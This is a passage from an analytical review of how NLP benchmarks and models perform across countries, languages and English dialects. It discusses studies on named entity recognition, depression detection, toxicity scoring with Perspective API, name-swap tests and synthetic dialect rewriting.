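In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the details from each paper, checked the results by hand, and counted each dataset once even if several benchmarks had reused it.

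Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Many other languages appear in only one, so nobody can check a surprising score against a second test. The paper reports that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, but its count of 48 out of 219 is 22%.

Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages with datasets, at 62, followed by Europe with 45 and South Asia with 43. The Americas have 14, Central Asia has nine, and Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages, has two. These figures count languages, not countries or people, and each language counts once, however many datasets it has. Africa's lead therefore doesn't mean that models are tested most there. Spanish also counts as one language wherever the text comes from, so the figures cannot show the imbalance that Tonneau and colleagues found between Spain and Peru.

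The range of tasks tested differs even more between languages. The ten languages with the most digital resources, such as English and Chinese, have tests for a median of 14 of the survey's 15 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests for one to three. In this last group, translation makes up 29% of the testing and sentiment or other classification 25%, while coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. A developer could truthfully report that a model performs well on a benchmark in one of these languages without any evidence about whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language.

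More than half of dataset-language pairs are translations from English, so even a language with several tests may have few that describe its speakers' surroundings.

### Missing records and missing countries

None of these surveys can show that a country is absent from benchmark data, because they find only countries that are recorded in the places the researchers searched. Besides their automatic survey, Nwatu and colleagues had people search by country for datasets in papers and on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The manual search produced 1,480 entries and found datasets with direct evidence for 192 of the 197 countries, compared with 158 in the automatic survey. At least 34 of the 39 countries that had seemed to have no data therefore had some.

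The automatic survey also misses countries that papers do document. People had found direct evidence of a country for 181 of the 225 automatic records that the team could match to the hand-made collection. The automatic method named a country for only 87 of these 181. Of the countries it did name, 95% were right, because the team had designed it to leave a blank whenever it was unsure.

The hand-made collection started from countries, so it probably contains a larger share of well-documented datasets than the field as a whole. The random check of 400 early results is more representative. It contained 287 usable datasets, and the reviewers found no evidence of a country for 98 of them, or 34%. If the other 189 all had at least indirect evidence, then the 74% figure for datasets with no country is partly due to the cautious method, and the share whose papers give no clue may be closer to a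 third.

Records without a country include English more often (71%) than records with direct evidence of one (50%). Researchers who work on Yoruba or Peruvian Spanish usually have a reason to name the place, while those who collect English text often do not think of it as coming from anywhere in particular. The United States and Britain may therefore account for a larger share of the data than of the mentions.

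These records don't show how much larger the true share is. The United States appears in 631 of the 13,462 records, or 4.7%. If none of the 11,015 records without direct evidence contained American data, the true share would be 4.7%, and if all of them did, it would be 86.5%. Likewise, the share for a country with no mentions could be zero or much higher. An undocumented benchmark is not evidence that its data includes or excludes a particular country, or that it covers the whole world.

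When the country of the data is unknown, reviewers sometimes report its language instead. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies that used posts to detect mental illness, mainly depression. About two-thirds of the studies used Twitter, and more than 90% used posts in English. According to the review's summary, most studies focused on users from the United States and Europe.

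However, only about a third of the 47 studies reported any location. Some of those fit the description, including one that took tweets from seven American cities and one that studied users in Spain and Portugal. For the rest, Cao and colleagues inferred from the language of the posts that the data leaned towards English-speaking countries. They may well be right, given who tweets in English, but an English post about depression could also come from Manila or Lagos. They also included only studies published in English, so they would have missed any published only in Portuguese or Japanese.

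## Models trained on one country's text and tested on another's

The mix of countries in benchmark data matters if models do worse on text from the countries left out. Researchers test this by training a model on one country's text and scoring it on another's. The score usually falls, but this may be partly because the second test is harder, more recent or labelled under different rules. The clearest evidence therefore comes from scoring a locally trained model and an outside one on the same test, as in the comparison of the two versions of XLM-T on Nigerian tweets.

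### Names in English news

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and classifying each as a person, place, organisation or something else. Most English systems learn it from CoNLL 2003, which contains mainly British news stories, or from OntoNotes, which is more American. For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers work well on Global Englishes?*, Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) collected 1,075 English-language news articles from Asia, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the Indigenous press of Canada and Oceania. Annotators in Ghana labelled the names, and reviewers checked their work. The researchers then trained the same system, built on the language model RoBERTa, on different collections and calculated its F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100.

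| Training text | CoNLL test | Worldwide test | Indigenous news only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 92.5 | 83.3 | 76.1 |
| Worldwide | 75.7 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Both | 92.0 | 90.1 | 87.3 |

The CoNLL-trained model scored 9.2 points lower on worldwide news than on CoNLL. Some of this drop would probably occur with any training data, because even the model trained on worldwide news scored only 90.2 on the worldwide test. Training on worldwide news instead of CoNLL raised the score on that test by 6.9 points, and on Indigenous news by 10.7. The Indigenous figure is less certain because the collection has only 87 Indigenous articles, about a fifth of them for testing. But Indigenous news also had the lowest score with every other system the team tested.

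Many of the errors involved unfamiliar names. The CoNLL-trained model labelled Garma, an Indigenous festival in northern Australia, as a place. When the team replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving" in the same sentence, the model labelled it as an event. The model also split the name of the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol and labelled "Seychellois", meaning from the Seychelles, as an organisation.

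The model trained on worldwide news scored almost 17 points below the CoNLL-trained one on the CoNLL test. Different labelling rules are a more likely cause than unfamiliar names. British names should have been easy for the model, since RoBERTa had already learned from sources such as Wikipedia. It scored 94.9 for people on that test but only 63.1 for organisations, and there is more room to disagree over what counts as an organisation than over what counts as a person.

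Shan and colleagues found that CoNLL labels "US$" and "A$" as names but not the yen, the zloty or the Romanian leu. The worldwide collection labels every currency, so a CoNLL-trained model loses points if it follows its training data and skips rupees or baht. Missing all 470 currency names in the worldwide test set, out of about 15,500 names, would lower F1 by only a little more than one point. Currencies are therefore a small part of the gap, but there may be other labelling differences that nobody has counted.

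The drop was larger for models trained on OntoNotes, from 91.4 to 76.9, even though the team wrote its labelling instructions to match that collection. OntoNotes often includes "the" in names such as "the White House", while the worldwide collection rarely does. Training on both gave 86.9 on worldwide news, below the 89.3 from training on worldwide news alone, as one would expect if the labels in the two collections sometimes contradict each other.

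The articles also differ in date. To test whether this mattered, Shan and colleagues added news from 2020, labelled by CoNLL's rules, to the CoNLL training data. The score on worldwide news rose from 83.3 to 84.6, compared with 90.1 when they added worldwide news instead. The age of the training data seems to matter a little, although some of the worldwide articles describe events from 2022, which news from 2020 could not cover.

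Another possibility is that any extra training data would have helped. To check this, the team tested on Asian news and compared adding other regions' articles to CoNLL with adding only the Asian articles. In the table below, a token is a word or punctuation mark, and coverage is the share of names in the Asian test that also appear in the training data.

| Training text | Tokens | Coverage | F1 on Asian news |
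|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 204,000 | 32% | 85.2 |
| CoNLL and the four other regions | 522,000 | 41% | 88.5 |
| CoNLL and Asia | 352,000 | 55% | 90.4 |
| CoNLL and all five regions | 670,000 | 57% | 92.3 |

The Asian articles raised the score by 5.2 points. Articles from the other four regions raised it by 3.3, though they contained more than twice as much text. The team concluded that Asian text was more useful per word.

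The same figures show that only part of the gap is specific to Asia. Adding Latin American articles alone raised the score by 2.6 points, although it raised coverage of Asian names by only four percentage points. Those articles probably taught the model little about Asia, but they may have taught it the collection's labelling rules, such as treating every currency as a name. Asian text accounts for 3.8 of the 7.1 points between the first and last rows if it is added after the other regions' text, and 5.2 if it is added first. Between half and three-quarters of the gap is therefore probably specific to Asia.

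The 92.3 may be slightly too high. The team split articles at random between training and test sets within each region, so stories about the same local politician could appear in both. The team thinks this is unlikely for international news because it chose stories of regional interest, but local stories could still overlap. Any overlap would raise the scores of the models trained on worldwide news and leave the 83.3 unchanged.

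The size of the gap also depends on the system. Among widely used software packages, the largest Flair model fell from 91.7 on CoNLL to 85.8 on worldwide news. The small model of spaCy, which was trained on OntoNotes, fell from 84.5 to 57.2 on worldwide news and 41.9 on Indigenous news. Better language models narrowed the gap, but models trained on many languages did no better than English ones. The original test scores understate the difference between Flair and spaCy's small model, which is about seven points on those tests and nearly 29 on worldwide news.

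### Depression on Twitter

A regional gap is harder to interpret when a detector also changes how readily it flags people. Ali and colleagues trained depression detectors on the Coppersmith and Shen datasets described earlier and tested them on 531 users, made up of the 267 people from seven countries with confirmed disclosures and 264 comparison users. The Global North countries were the United States, Britain and Australia, and the Global South countries were the Philippines, South Africa, India and Nigeria.

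The team trained two detectors on each dataset. The first, logistic regression, adds up weights for the words a person uses. The second, MentalLongformer, is a language model that can read long documents and was adapted to mental-health text.

| Detector | Training data | F1, North | F1, South | Recall, North | Recall, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Coppersmith | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
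| MentalLongformer | Coppersmith | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | Shen | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| MentalLongformer | Shen | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All four detectors had a higher F1 in the North. The best, MentalLongformer trained on Shen's data, had scored 0.92 on held-out users from that dataset. Its F1 fell by 0.24 on new users in the North, twice the 0.12 gap between North and South. The new users differed from Shen's in more than country. Ali's team searched for phrases such as "I am depressed" as well as announced diagnoses, and collected tweets from 2015 to 2022.

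The best detector's F1 of 0.68 in the North is also a weak result. If each region had as many comparison users as depressed ones, which was nearly true of the dataset as a whole, a program that flagged everybody would have an F1 of 0.67. The detector's precision, calculated from its F1 and recall, was about 0.55 in the North and 0.67 in the South. With equal numbers in each region, it would have flagged about 75% of the comparison users in the North and 23% in the South, and classified about 58% of Northern users and 62% of Southern users correctly.

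The detector therefore found more depressed people in the North mainly because it flagged most people there. One possible reason is that Shen's comparison tweets all came from a single month, so the model may have learned to recognise that month instead of good mental health and treated many other tweets as signs of depression. That would not explain why it flagged fewer people in the South.

The detectors trained on Coppersmith's data give better evidence of a regional gap, despite their lower scores. In both regions, roughly four in five of the people they flagged were depressed, but they flagged 45% to 47% of depressed users in the North and only 17% in the South.

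Grouping countries as the "Global South" hides large differences between them. The best detector found 25 of 35 depressed users in South Africa, 13 of 19 in India, 18 of 58 in the Philippines and 5 of 15 in Nigeria. Its F1 was 0.70 for India and 0.67 for South Africa, compared with 0.64 for the United States. Ali and colleagues write that all their models struggled with users from Nigeria and India. This is true of the other three detectors, but the best one struggled only with Nigeria.

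The Indian and Nigerian samples are too small to estimate recall precisely. With 13 of 19 Indian users detected, the true recall for users like these could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 85%. With 5 of 15 Nigerian users detected, the range is 15% to 58%. Detecting one more or one fewer Nigerian user would change the Nigerian recall by almost seven percentage points.

The team examined individual errors and found some possible causes. Common words among Nigerian and Indian users included "god", "life" and "love", while users in the North more often wrote about "work", "day" and "time". Some misclassified users mixed English with Tagalog or Hausa. This mixing could explain part of the poor result in the Philippines, where nearly half of the Southern users lived, but the team did not rerun the test without the mixed posts.

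### Fifteen American cities

Scores can vary almost as much within one country, as they did between Houston and Detroit when Lwowski and colleagues tested offensive-language detectors trained on OLID. The share of sampled tweets that were offensive also differed across the 15 cities in that test, from 23% in Miami to 45% in El Paso, and F1 depends on that share.

Call the share π, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f, as in the earlier formula for precision. Then

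F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

If a detector had a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 13% in every city, close to the averages over all the cities, its F1 would still be higher in cities where a larger share of tweets is offensive.

| City | Offensive tweets | F1 expected from that share alone | Actual average F1 | Actual average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 23% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
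| Houston | 32% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Detroit | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| El Paso | 45% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Class balance alone would put Detroit three points ahead of Houston, but the actual gap was nearly 13 points, so about three-quarters of it needs another explanation. The detectors had similar false-alarm rates in the two cities, 15.5% in Detroit and 14.5% in Houston, so the difference lies in the offensive tweets they missed. Judging by their scores, they caught about 69% of offensive tweets in Detroit and 55% in Houston.

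Miami and El Paso have the same F1, but the detectors did better than expected in Miami and worse than expected in El Paso. The city that appears worst served is Houston by F1, El Paso by accuracy, and Phoenix by false alarm rate, which was 16.7% there and 9.3% in Miami. Each city had only 900 to 1,000 tweets, and the team estimated that an accuracy difference of less than about five points could be due to chance.

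Some of the missed posts reflect a change in labelling. The graduate students who first labelled the tweets often marked mentions of the "Wuhan virus" as not offensive, but Lwowski's team later decided that such terms were offensive. The OLID detectors were trained on tweets written before the pandemic and could not have learned this rule, so cities where people used the phrase more often would have more missed posts.

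All five kinds of detector trained on OLID had a higher average F1 across the 15 cities than on OLID's held-out tweets. The convolutional network, for example, averaged 0.694 on the cities and scored 0.657 on OLID. A detector's average score can therefore be higher on new data than on the original test set, even when it scores much lower on one city than on another.

The team also tested whether the detectors raised more false alarms in cities with larger minority populations. The correlation was close to zero for both the share of Black residents (0.10) and the share of Hispanic residents (−0.02). But the detectors wrongly flagged 15.4% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English, compared with 9.2% of those in standard American English.

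These findings are compatible. Lwowski and colleagues point out that many Black Americans seldom write in African-American English, and that arguments about Covid-19 affected the errors more. Fifteen cities are too few to detect a modest relationship, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The city averages therefore can't rule out unequal treatment of people within a city, and the difference between dialects is direct evidence of such treatment.

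### Hate speech in Spanish

With Spanish, researchers can test a model on text from another country without changing the language. For *Multilingual Resources for Offensive Language Detection*, Arango, Pérez and colleagues (2022) collected 9,834 tweets from Chile using 132 search terms suggested by Chilean students, and three Chileans labelled the tweets. Hate speech made up 6.4% of the tweets, and some of it targeted the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, who will seldom appear in hate speech from Spain.

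The team trained three published detectors on this collection or on the Spanish or English tweets from a 2019 hate-speech competition. One measure it used was ROC AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Unlike F1, ROC AUC doesn't change with the share of hateful posts. The table shows the best of the three detectors in each direction.

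| Training tweets | Test tweets | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, Spanish | Chilean | 53.0 |
| Chilean | Competition, Spanish | 64.2 |
| Competition, English | Chilean | 60.9 |
| Competition, English | Competition, Spanish | 73.1 |

Training on the competition's Spanish was almost useless for detecting hate in Chilean tweets, and the other two detectors did slightly worse than guessing. A simple detector trained and tested on Chilean tweets scored 79.8, so the task was possible. Arango and colleagues read the poor results as evidence that the two varieties of Spanish differ and that people in the two places hate different groups.

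The way each team chose and labelled its tweets may matter more than the country. A detector trained on English tweets did better on Chilean tweets than one trained on Spanish tweets, and the best transfer in the table is from English to Spanish within the competition. If national variety were the main obstacle, detectors should transfer better within a language than between languages. The competition's English and Spanish tweets came from the same project, while a different team collected the Chilean ones, with different search terms and annotators.

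It is also unclear which country the competition's Spanish tweets represent. The team describes them in one place as coming from Spain, but found locations for only a few, some in Spain and some in Mexico. The experiment is good evidence that a Chilean detector needs Chilean data, but weak evidence about the difference between Chile and Spain. Measuring that difference would require collections built by the same method in both countries.

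### Australian, Indian and British English

Studies of more recent language models come closer to that design. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of Google Places reviews and Reddit comments, with text from both sources for each of three countries. Native speakers labelled each text as positive or negative, and as sarcastic or not. The team trained nine models, from older ones such as BERT to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and tested each on text from the country it had trained on.

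The scores below are macro F1, averaged over the nine models. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

| Task | Australia | India | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment in Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in every row, even though they had trained on it. Training on local data did not remove the gap, but the three tests are not equally difficult.

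For sarcasm, class balance may explain the whole gap between countries. The annotators marked 42% of the Australian comments as sarcastic, 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian. A detector that caught 60% of sarcastic comments in each country and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest would have a macro F1 of 0.70 in Australia, 0.68 in Britain and 0.63 in India. The study's scores had the same order and a gap of the same size. The comments also came from different kinds of forums, including a politics forum for Australia and a Bollywood gossip forum for India.

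The Reddit sentiment results are better evidence that models have real difficulty with Indian English. The models did better on the British comments even though those were more lopsided, with only 12% positive against 25% of the Indian ones. The Indian comments averaged 27 words, against 38 for the British and 52 for the Australian, and more of them mixed languages. *BESSTIE*'s documentation, *Dataset Details*, attributes the lower Indian scores to dialect features and language-mixing. The shorter comments may also have contributed, since they give a model less information.

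The shares of positive texts in Australian and Indian reviews were almost equal, so class balance can't explain the 30-point gap between the two countries. But that gap is an average across models, including some that barely learned the task. Qwen2.5 averaged 0.45 on reviews across the three countries, about the score for labeling every review positive. Mistral's model averaged 0.91, so it can't have scored much below 0.72 on Indian reviews.

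In an earlier trial, the team trained a small model, DistilBERT, on labels taken from the reviewers' own star ratings. It scored 0.79 for Australia, 0.76 for India and 0.81 for Britain. The gap in reviews is much smaller for some models and labels than for others. Each country had one annotator, who labelled all its texts, so a personal habit of the Indian annotator could affect every Indian score. When second annotators relabelled 50 texts from each country, their agreement with the first was slightly higher for India than for Australia.

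*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), which describes an early version of the benchmark, warns that people who post reviews in Australia don't necessarily use Australian English. Srirag's team later excluded tourist attractions for this reason. It also asked an Indian and a British annotator to identify the variety of 300 texts. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed most often on Indian texts. Australian and British texts may therefore be too similar for a difference between their scores to show much about dialect.

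Srirag and colleagues also trained models on one country's text and tested them on another's. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that the models transferred less well from Australian and British English to Indian English, especially for sarcasm. The different shares of sarcastic comments complicate this comparison too, because a model trained on data where 42% of comments are sarcastic will tend to predict too much sarcasm where only 13% are.

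Newer models still have trouble with sarcasm, but published scores don't always separate the countries. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same benchmark. Before any extra training, the models scored 85% to 87% on sentiment and 34% to 38% on sarcasm, with all three countries pooled.

The team then continued training the models on about 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and regions, including Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. Qwen3 rose from 37.5% to 42.8% on sarcasm, but Llama fell from 38.3% to 34.9% and Gemma from 34.4% to 12.5%. Further instruction training brought Gemma back to only 25.8%. Adding text from many countries was therefore not a reliable remedy. It had helped every system the team retrained in the news experiment, but those articles were labelled for the task, unlike the 20 million tokens.

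Slang also remains a weakness. *Far Out* (2026) tested seven models on Australian and Indian expressions, asking them to predict a missing slang term or choose it from several options. The larger models did better than older ones but still had significant difficulty with local slang, for example in Australian English. Models did best on Australian English in *BESSTIE*, so a country's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

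Some failures may occur because a model doesn't use context that it could recall if prompted. *Nek Minit* (2025) prompted models to consider the background to a remark before explaining its sarcasm. This helped with Australian and Indian comments but was unnecessary on FLUTE, an existing dataset of figurative language, perhaps because the models already knew the mostly Western context that FLUTE relies on. The test included only sarcastic comments, so it could not show whether the prompt also makes models find sarcasm where there is none.

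Work published up to 2026 still found gaps between varieties of English, most clearly for sarcasm and slang, but nobody has shown how large these gaps are in the strongest models. Painter's team and *Far Out* tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

A small model trained on local examples is still the better choice for some tasks. *Small Wins Big* (2026) compared large language models with DistilBERT on sarcasm in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. DistilBERT reached 64.5% accuracy after training on English sarcasm, and it did best of all after training on sarcastic Hinglish. After training on Hinglish posts labelled only as positive or negative, it reached 58.9%, close to the best large model.

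## Experiments that change only the names, the dialect or the labellers

The Chilean tweets and the competition's Spanish tweets differed in search terms and annotators as well as in country, and larger samples would not separate the effects of these differences. An experiment can separate them by changing one factor and keeping the rest the same.

Two countries' datasets differ in their answer keys and in the topic, names, dialect and length of their texts, so comparing a model's scores on them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Researchers can instead change only the names in the texts, or only the grammar, keep the same answer key, and compare the model's scores before and after. They can also keep the texts unchanged, ask people in two countries to label them, and compare the model's scores against each set of labels.

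Altering the texts works only if the original answers are still right for the altered versions and those versions resemble something a person would write. Most doubts about these experiments concern one of these conditions.

### Words that raise a toxicity score

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) studied Perspective API, a free service that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 that used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. If the service misjudges one region's words,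 this filtering can remove harmless text from that region.

Ghosh's team gave examples of sentences that differ in only a word or phrase.

| Sentence | Score | Changed to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for suffering "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
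| An exclamation with an abusive Hindi word | 0.10 | The same exclamation with its English equivalent | 0.97 |

Perspective gave a high score to "Tamilians", a harmless term for Tamil speakers, who are mostly from southern India. It gave low scores to Indian insults such as "presstitutes", which is used against journalists.

Hand-picked pairs can't show how widespread such errors are, so the team searched for them in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. It ran Perspective on the tweets and looked for words that were more common in each country's high-scoring tweets than in its other tweets. The statistical test accounted for each word's expected frequency, so that a rare word could not top the list by luck. Because this test alone mostly finds swear words that people use everywhere, the team also pooled equal numbers of high-scoring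 tweets from the seven countries and kept only the words that one country used more often than the pool would predict. This left 260 to 666 words per country, with the fewest for Jamaica and the most for India.

A word can be common in high-scoring tweets because it raises the score, or only because it often appears beside insults. To tell these apart, the team replaced "person" with each noun and name in 33 template sentences. The templates included "You are a person", which scored 0.107 before the replacement, and hostile sentences such as "I really hate it when person is there". The team then sorted the words into four clusters, grouping those whose 33 new scores followed similar patterns.

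| Effect on the template scores | Examples from India | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them, most in the middle of the range | "muslim", "hindu", "feminist" | The model treats harmless words as toxic |
| Raises them all to a high level | "morons", "scum" | The model has learned these insults |
| Raises low scores but hardly changes high ones | "presstitute" | The model has only a weak signal for a local insult |
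| Hardly changes them | "journalist", "congi" (a slur for supporters of the Congress party) | The word is harmless, or the model has not learned the insult |

To check these explanations, the team asked 25 people in each country to rate words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive or highly offensive. On average, Indian raters found words like "hindu" that raised the scores no more offensive than words that left the scores unchanged, but they did find words like "presstitute" more offensive. In Nigeria, the supposedly harmless words that raised the scores included "maggot" and "junkie" as well as "feminist" and "africans". Raters there found this group more offensive than the words with no effect, so some of the higher scores were probably right.

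The raters judged single words, while Perspective scored whole sentences. Replacing "person" with "muslim" in "I really dislike person" turns a personal remark into hostility towards a religion, which arguably deserves a higher score. The rise is a clear error only in neutral sentences such as "You are a person", and the largest rises for these words were in the middle of the range. The study also included no tweets from the United States or Britain, so it shows that Perspective misjudges Indian and Nigerian words, but not how much more often this happens than with American words.

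The team could not retrain Perspective, so it tried to correct a similar detector trained on public comments that Jigsaw had released. It deleted every training comment that contained any of 120 suspect words. The detector's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.60, and its bias against those words got slightly worse on most measures. Further training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word kept F1 at 0.69 but barely reduced the bias. Because the bias remained after the deletions, the team concluded that it probably came from DistilBERT, the underlying language model, which had already been trained on a much larger body of text. Cleaning the labelled data may therefore not be enough to correct a regional bias.

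Nobody can repeat the 2021 experiment exactly. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues describe a check in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of the prompts in a standard test set as toxic. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, so outsiders who measure a disparity cannot trace its cause. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, but researchers can't use them to find out how it would score a new template sentence.

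### Names from other countries

Swapping names is a cleaner test when the task is to find names, because a swapped person's name is still a person's name and the right answer usually stays the same. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person's name in the CoNLL 2003 test articles with one name, such as "John Smith", and scored a system on the altered articles. They repeated this with 20 names for each of the 15 most populous countries, without changing the training data. The scores below are for a system built on BERT.

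| Names in the test articles | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Common American | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Nigerian | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| Difficult American | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Precision stayed close to 98 throughout, so the system rarely mistook other words for people. It missed more of the people with Vietnamese names, although the surrounding sentences were the same.

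Country explains only part of this pattern. The difficult American set contained Native American and African American names, as well as names that are also places or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown". Only Indonesian and Vietnamese names had a lower F1 than this set, while Indian, Russian and Mexican names scored higher than the names in the original articles. An older system that Agarwal's team tested had an F1 of 37.8 on "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 on the Vietnamese name "My On", which is also two English words. The accuracy of such a system seems to depend on whether a name appeared in its training data and whether the name could be something else.

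The older system often ignored the surrounding words. In the phrase "the Italian newspaper Gazzetta dello Sport", it correctly labelled the newspaper as an organisation. When the team substituted the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong, the system labelled the name as a person, even though the word "newspaper" came directly before it.

Agarwal's team also replaced the names of people, places and organisations together, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. BERT's F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese names. Shan and colleagues found larger drops on real news from around the world, but differences in labelling rules contributed to them.

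Name swaps can also test a classifier on texts that nobody has labelled. If it labels a tweet about Alexander as hateful but not the same tweet about a man with a Moroccan name, at least one of the labels is usually wrong. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used name swaps in 8,891 random English tweets to test widely used classifiers for hate speech, emotion and other categories.

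British names raised the number of tweets classified as hateful by 23.5% compared with the original tweets, Indian names by 10% and Moroccan names by 2%. Moroccan names raised the number classified as angry by 60.3%, and British names by 2.7%. The hate classifier was therefore more likely to flag attacks on people with British names, while the emotion classifier was more likely to label tweets as angry when the names were Moroccan. Only the emotion result fits a simple claim that models are harsher towards foreign names.

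The percentages make the change in hate predictions look larger than it is, because hateful tweets are rare. British names reduced the number of tweets classified as harmless by only 0.2%. Replacing names also made the sentiment classifier more negative for every country, perhaps because the edited tweets were slightly unnatural. The differences between countries are therefore better evidence than the figure for any one country.

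Newer work on names often compares different questions instead of swapping names in the same one. *NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names. Accuracy varied with the origin of the name and was not highest for English names. The questions were about different people, so some of the variation may come from how obscure those people were.

### Standard English rewritten as a dialect

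A dialect is harder to change than a name because it affects the whole sentence. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) uses 189 rules to rewrite standard American English into 50 other varieties, based on a catalogue in which linguists have recorded the grammar of each. One rule for Singapore English turns a passive such as "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold". The program always applies a feature that is obligatory in the dialect, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. It changes grammar but not vocabulary, so it does not add local words such as "presstitute".

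The team used it on CoQA, which tests a model on a series of questions about a passage. They rewrote the questions in dialect and left the passages in standard English, as if a dialect speaker were searching ordinary documents. RoBERTa got these F1 scores when trained on standard questions and when trained on questions rewritten into the test dialect.

| Dialect of the questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on the same dialect |
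|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| Urban African-American | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| Singapore | 68.8 | 80.2 |

The passages and the correct answers were the same in every row, so the 13-point drop for Singapore English comes from the rewritten grammar. Training on rewritten questions recovered most of the lost points.

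That recovery was measured on text made by the same rules, which may be easier than real speech. The team therefore showed the rewritten questions to speakers of Indian and Chicano English and asked them to correct or remove anything ungrammatical. The speakers accepted 66.1% of the Indian questions that the program had altered and 82.7% of the Chicano ones. BERT scored 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the rule-made Indian ones and 72.3 on the corrected ones. The rules overstated the drop by nearly a third, probably because they used more dialect features per sentence than people do. The corrected questions still began as the program's output, so they may contain less variety than questions a speaker of Indian English would write from scratch.

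Inserting dialect features by rule can also understate how much a model's score drops. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African-American English to rewrite 1,216 benchmark problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the originals and 71.6% of the rewritten problems. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. Scores fell less when the team made synthetic changes and inserted features of African-American English by rule. The team attributed the rest of the drop to conversational conventions that grammar rules do not capture.

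The two results are compatible, since rules can overuse the grammar they cover while leaving out everything else. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found that applying every rule wherever possible still produced text less dialectal than real text, because the list of dialect markers was too short. More synthetic training examples helped a model identify a speaker's region but did not clearly improve its comprehension.

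The 240 planning problems, in which a model works out how long a set of overlapping jobs will take, make up a fifth of the collection but account for about 80% of GPT-4o's overall drop. Its success rate on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the team told it to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the rewritten planning problems, and the overall gap shrank from 11.6 to 4.3 points. A single average would have wrongly suggested a general weakness with the dialect, because most of the drop came from long planning questions answered without step-by-step reasoning.

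Human rewriting is expensive, so newer studies use language models instead. *EnDive* (2025) prompted GPT-4o with three examples of each dialect. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a model step-by-step instructions for each grammatical feature and had a second model reject rewrites that changed the meaning. They rewrote six benchmarks into 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of learner's English and tested seven models.

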